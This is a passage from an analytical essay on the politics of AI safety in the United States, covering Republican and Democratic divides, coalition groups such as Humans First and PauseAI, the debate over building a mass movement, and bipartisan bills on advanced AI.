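Trump's position is further from Republican voters than the overall party gap suggests. He has called warnings about AI a hoax and rejected a slowdown, and he says the companies that signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September will police themselves. Yet over half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. Those who do may not want the government to act, but few polled Republicans think there is nothing to worry about. In Politico's poll, more of Trump's voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue.

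Trump has given AI risk some attention. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and his administration has agreed to discuss AI with China. A Republican official could cite either as a reason to take the risk seriously without contradicting the president. Supporting binding rules is harder, because Trump has opposed them directly.

In September, Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Most Democratic officials have not gone as far as Sanders, and some, such as Colorado's governor, have resisted much milder rules.

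Several prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, also disagree with the White House, mostly over children, jobs and states' rights. On these issues, a Republican can criticise technology companies without endorsing a slowdown in AI. Many Republican congressional candidates moved away from Trump's position on data centres as the election approached because they had to answer to local voters, but there is no equivalent local dispute over catastrophic risk.

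The gap between voters and officials is clearest among state attorneys general. Republican and Democratic voters give similar priority to human control of AI, but when attorneys general asked Congress in September to regulate advanced AI, 24 Democrats and one Republican signed. Part of the difference arises because the voters endorsed a goal, while the attorneys general had to endorse federal regulation. Even so, nearly equal support among voters for human control is a poor guide to how many Republicans in office will vote for a particular way of achieving it.

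Supporters of regulation took encouragement from the midterms. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, headlined the November 10 issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". The headline is a reasonable description of who won, but a much less certain sign of what voters wanted, since Democrats did well whatever they said about AI, and most of the Republicans whom the main pro-safeguards network backed in close races lost. Victories for those Republicans would have been useful evidence that a candidate can win as a Republican on AI safety. Their defeat also leaves fewer members of the party in Congress with a stake in the subject.

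## Can an AI safety movement recruit from both left and right?

Republican members of Congress would have more reason to act on catastrophic AI risk if organised voters in their own party asked them to. Since 2025, several groups have tried to recruit both conservatives and liberals to this cause. People as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader have signed their statements, but far fewer people have attended their meetings and protests.

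### Who has signed

The Future of Life Institute gets most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Its October 2025 proposal for a conditional ban on superintelligence has more than 100,000 signatories, including Bannon, the Duchess of Sussex and one of the Pope's advisers on AI. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, also endorsed the proposal.

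*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes much further. Its 33 principles include the same ban, off-switches for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Its supporters include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Glenn Beck and Susan Rice signed it, as did Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate who has run for president from the left.

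The signatories also include religious leaders, such as Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and bereaved parents, such as Megan Garcia and Joann Bogard of ParentsSOS. As in earlier causes, supporters have different reasons. One supporter quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families, while a trade unionist would probably describe the problem differently.

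A long list of signatories is weak evidence of commitment. The organisations that signed the Declaration include a travel website and a Norwegian secondary school, and some are listed twice. The Project Liberty Institute signed but said that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. Bannon, Beck, Nader and Rice hold no office, so they will not have to vote on a bill.

Bannon and Bernie Sanders both took part in a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. Sanders's spokesperson said the two would not share a stage and were not coordinating, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). The evangelicals and feminists behind the trafficking law had kept a similar distance, so neither side had to defend the other to its own followers. But a Republican senator who followed Bannon would be defying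 Trump, who had just phoned Nvidia's chief executive on stage to call the danger a hoax.

Some conservatives have tried to ask for regulation without breaking with the president. In May 2026, more than 60 people who described themselves as his loyal allies, including Bannon, urged the government to test and approve AI models, according to Media Matters.

### Who has turned up

Humans First is the most ambitious attempt to recruit members on the basis of this agreement. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. CAIS also lent Humans First money, which it had not repaid by August, and the group's chair wouldn't say how much.

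The group began with two wings. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who had helped get the permit for the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, recruited conservatives. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, recruited progressives.

In March about 75 people met in a Manhattan church to hear the group's case, which was then mainly that politicians should refuse AI companies' money. During the meeting David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared an essay attacking the group. His post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

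*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in Dossier, calls Humans First astroturf, meaning a campaign that pretends to be a spontaneous movement. It argues that the real organisers are effective altruists. Their philanthropic movement has funded much of the research on AI risk, and many conservatives consider it left-wing. The essay's author, Jordan Schachtel, advises a group that promotes Trump's AI policy.

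In April Humans First became an openly conservative organisation led by Kremer, and began to spin off its left wing as a separate group. Kremer explained that her members wouldn't trust an organisation whose other half had wanted Harris to win. The attacks from people close to Trump also seem to have contributed to the split. McCoy later left, and so did Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme who had helped found Humans First and wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

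The new version called a national day of protest against data centres on July 18. Organisers planned events in at least 125 places, including 16 in Texas and 11 in Georgia, according to The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows*. Transformer's reporter found just over 30 people at one in New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile account, describes sparse crowds at five others. If all 125 events went ahead and each drew about 30 people, the national total was around 4,000, compared with at least 750,000 at the nuclear freeze rally of 1982.

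The attacks continued after the group began calling itself conservative. Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, reported for Fox News that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped run the July protests. In March the group could have cited their involvement as evidence of its political breadth, but by July it made the conservative label look dishonest.

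The charge of astroturfing is partly fair. AI safety staff created the national organisation, and Jeremy Ornstein, who opened the New York meeting, signed the Declaration under CAIS's name. But the people in New Jersey included Democrats and Republicans, and the local organisers had been fighting a data centre before they saw an advertisement for the day of protest. Most knew little about Humans First except its name.

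### PauseAI and Encode

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. It has groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. After the Hugging Face break-in, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 during the week in September when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

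The American branch admits people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposals. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it must avoid a party split like the one over climate change "at all costs". Its executive director, Holly Elmore, said its protests have been small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A march in San Francisco in March 2026, where she spoke, attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men.

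Encode works on particular bills. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have used algorithms in bail decisions. It speaks for young people and has backed narrow proposals, such as the CHATBOT Act, alongside a pro-Trump think tank. A conservative senator can accept its help on chatbots without endorsing its views on superintelligence.

### Should anyone build a mass movement?

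Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants better regulation of advanced AI but argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good.

A movement needs a simple demand, and its members tend to see any change to it as a betrayal. But experts keep revising their views about which rules would help. Leicht says a movement built around regulating models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would already be out of date. (The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher.) Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone could check whether deaths were falling. Nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so leaders would have no agreed measure to justify a new demand. Leicht expects members to drift towards issues with wider appeal, such as inequality or dislike of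 big companies.

Leicht also thinks a movement could undermine existing support. In his view, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws because senators believed the public's opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors are known to have started a movement, opponents can dismiss all public concern as something those donors bought. He adds that extreme protesters would embarrass the experts who negotiate with officials. He would rather see several narrow groups like Encode, each speaking for a constituency that already exists.

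McCoy takes the opposite view in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He argues that persuasion will never match the industry's money unless AI safety advocates join with groups that have power of their own. He expects Congress to pass something on AI eventually, and whichever groups have organised by then to shape it. Schwartz and Paul similarly object to consensus movements because general goodwill can't force anyone to give way. The record of private persuasion gives McCoy some support. Advocates working inside government helped win Joe Biden's executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act, but Trump cancelled the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay the act.

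The two sides also disagree about whether radicals help. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked them, but they made insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people can tell the moderates from the radicals, but he doubts that they could in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

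Several of Leicht's predictions have come true. Within about four months of its launch, Humans First was campaigning mainly against data centres, and prominent allies of the president had called it a front. In April police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to answer questions about him.

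There is less evidence of the harm Leicht expected from this. Congress has not overridden state AI laws, and many Republican candidates moved away from Trump's position on data centres even after months of stories about who was behind the protests. Politicians seem to have cared more about angry voters in their districts than about who paid for a national group's website.

McCoy's side can't claim much of the credit, however. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did most to build support for action in Congress (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). No movement caused either event, and PauseAI's own growth followed the same news. So far, the organisations have done less than events to alarm people, and have benefited from the alarm. Their value may lie in having members, allies and draft laws ready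 when the next event comes.

Leicht wants AI safety advocates to take part in politics. In his 2026 essay *The Flood*, he expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and he wants them to support candidates across the political spectrum. He worries that the money will go to the few existing advocacy groups and make them an easy target.

### Do everyday worries lead people to catastrophic risk?

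Congress could satisfy several groups with concerns about AI and still leave the most powerful AI systems much as they are. A worried parent may want age limits on chatbots, an actor may want control over copies of her voice, and a farmer may want a planned data centre built somewhere else.

The Center for AI Safety helped to start the group behind the July protests, but its *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* argues that a company refused permission for a data centre in one state will build in another, and that a national ban would send construction abroad. Engineers can also train better models on the computers they already have. Local opposition might still slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. But a neighbour who objects to the noise has no reason to keep campaigning once the company has moved to the next county.

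On what appears to be a preview copy of its data-centre page, Humans First opposes a national moratorium and defends each community's right to refuse or to bargain. According to The New Republic's *It's a Good Thing*, Kremer calls the protests "the most important fight of our lifetime" because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity, but even if she got everything on that page, companies could still train any model they liked.

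Supporters of a broad movement think everyday worries lead people to larger ones. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy describes lost jobs and unwanted data centres as symptoms of unaccountable power in the hands of a few companies. Supporters also argue that extinction may not get onto the agenda without help from other causes. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

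*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about it, and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counters the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. Experiments haven't tested whether campaigns about present problems distract people from extinction. The Engagious focus groups suggest that such campaigns don't have to, because participants heard about familiar harms first and still found catastrophe plausible.

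Polls also give little sign that voters see a conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that, of 1,004 likely voters surveyed, 73 percent wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The institute campaigns for both, and respondents didn't have to choose between them.

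One concern about AI is more likely to crowd out another in Congress than in people's minds, because Congress has limited time and passes laws by bargaining. For example, the FRONTIER Act's preemption terms would preserve the state laws that parents' groups care about most, but could override the ones that matter most to people worried about catastrophic risk.

Election campaigns can narrow the agenda in the same way. Democrats ran no advertisements mentioning data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 in the 2026 cycle, according to a Politico investigation summarised in Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). Politico attributes the safety campaign's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into concrete worries about jobs, children and data centres. That may have been the best way to win votes, but a new member of Congress who promised to fight data centres can keep that promise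 without voting on rules for the most powerful models.

### Which demands have sponsors in both parties?

The table lists bills on advanced AI that had a lead sponsor from each party.

| Demand | Bill | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines for outside audits | VET AI Act, 2024 | Shelley Moore Capito, West Virginia | John Hickenlooper, Colorado |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, 2025 | Chuck Grassley, Iowa | Chris Coons, Delaware |
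| Incident reports and outside reviews | FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Jay Obernolte, California | Lori Trahan, Massachusetts |
| Liability for harm | AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Josh Hawley, Missouri | Dick Durbin, Illinois |
| Government testing before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Josh Hawley, Missouri | Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut |

Bills that demand less of companies tend to have more conventional Republican sponsors. Capito and Grassley are senior senators who rarely attack the technology industry as a whole. The two most demanding bills depend on Hawley, who attacks it constantly. One would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, as they can sue the maker of a faulty car. The other would bar companies from releasing their most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

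Other Republicans have not always supported Hawley. In December 2023 he asked the Senate to pass a bill, written with Blumenthal, that would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it. The liability bill will lose its Democratic sponsor when Durbin retires in January 2027.

A bill with a sponsor from each party can still lack support from both parties. Before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined strong federal rules with preemption of many state laws. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats signalled that they would oppose it because they didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

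The new Congress removes the first of those obstacles but not Trump's veto. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led on AI: Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana.

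He thinks large majorities in both parties might accept rules to stop China from stealing AI models, and perhaps whistleblower protection, incident reports and off-switches. He doesn't think two-thirds of Congress would vote to slow AI down. Support for slowing it comes mostly from the left. CAIS notes that the newly elected officials who favour a pause tend to be progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan.

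Wiblin expects this to change only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in, and he guesses that the slogan will then be "ban superintelligence". Bannon, Beck and Rice have already signed a version of that demand. A law would have to define superintelligence, name someone to judge when it was safe, and deal with companies in other countries. The signers have not had to agree on any of this.
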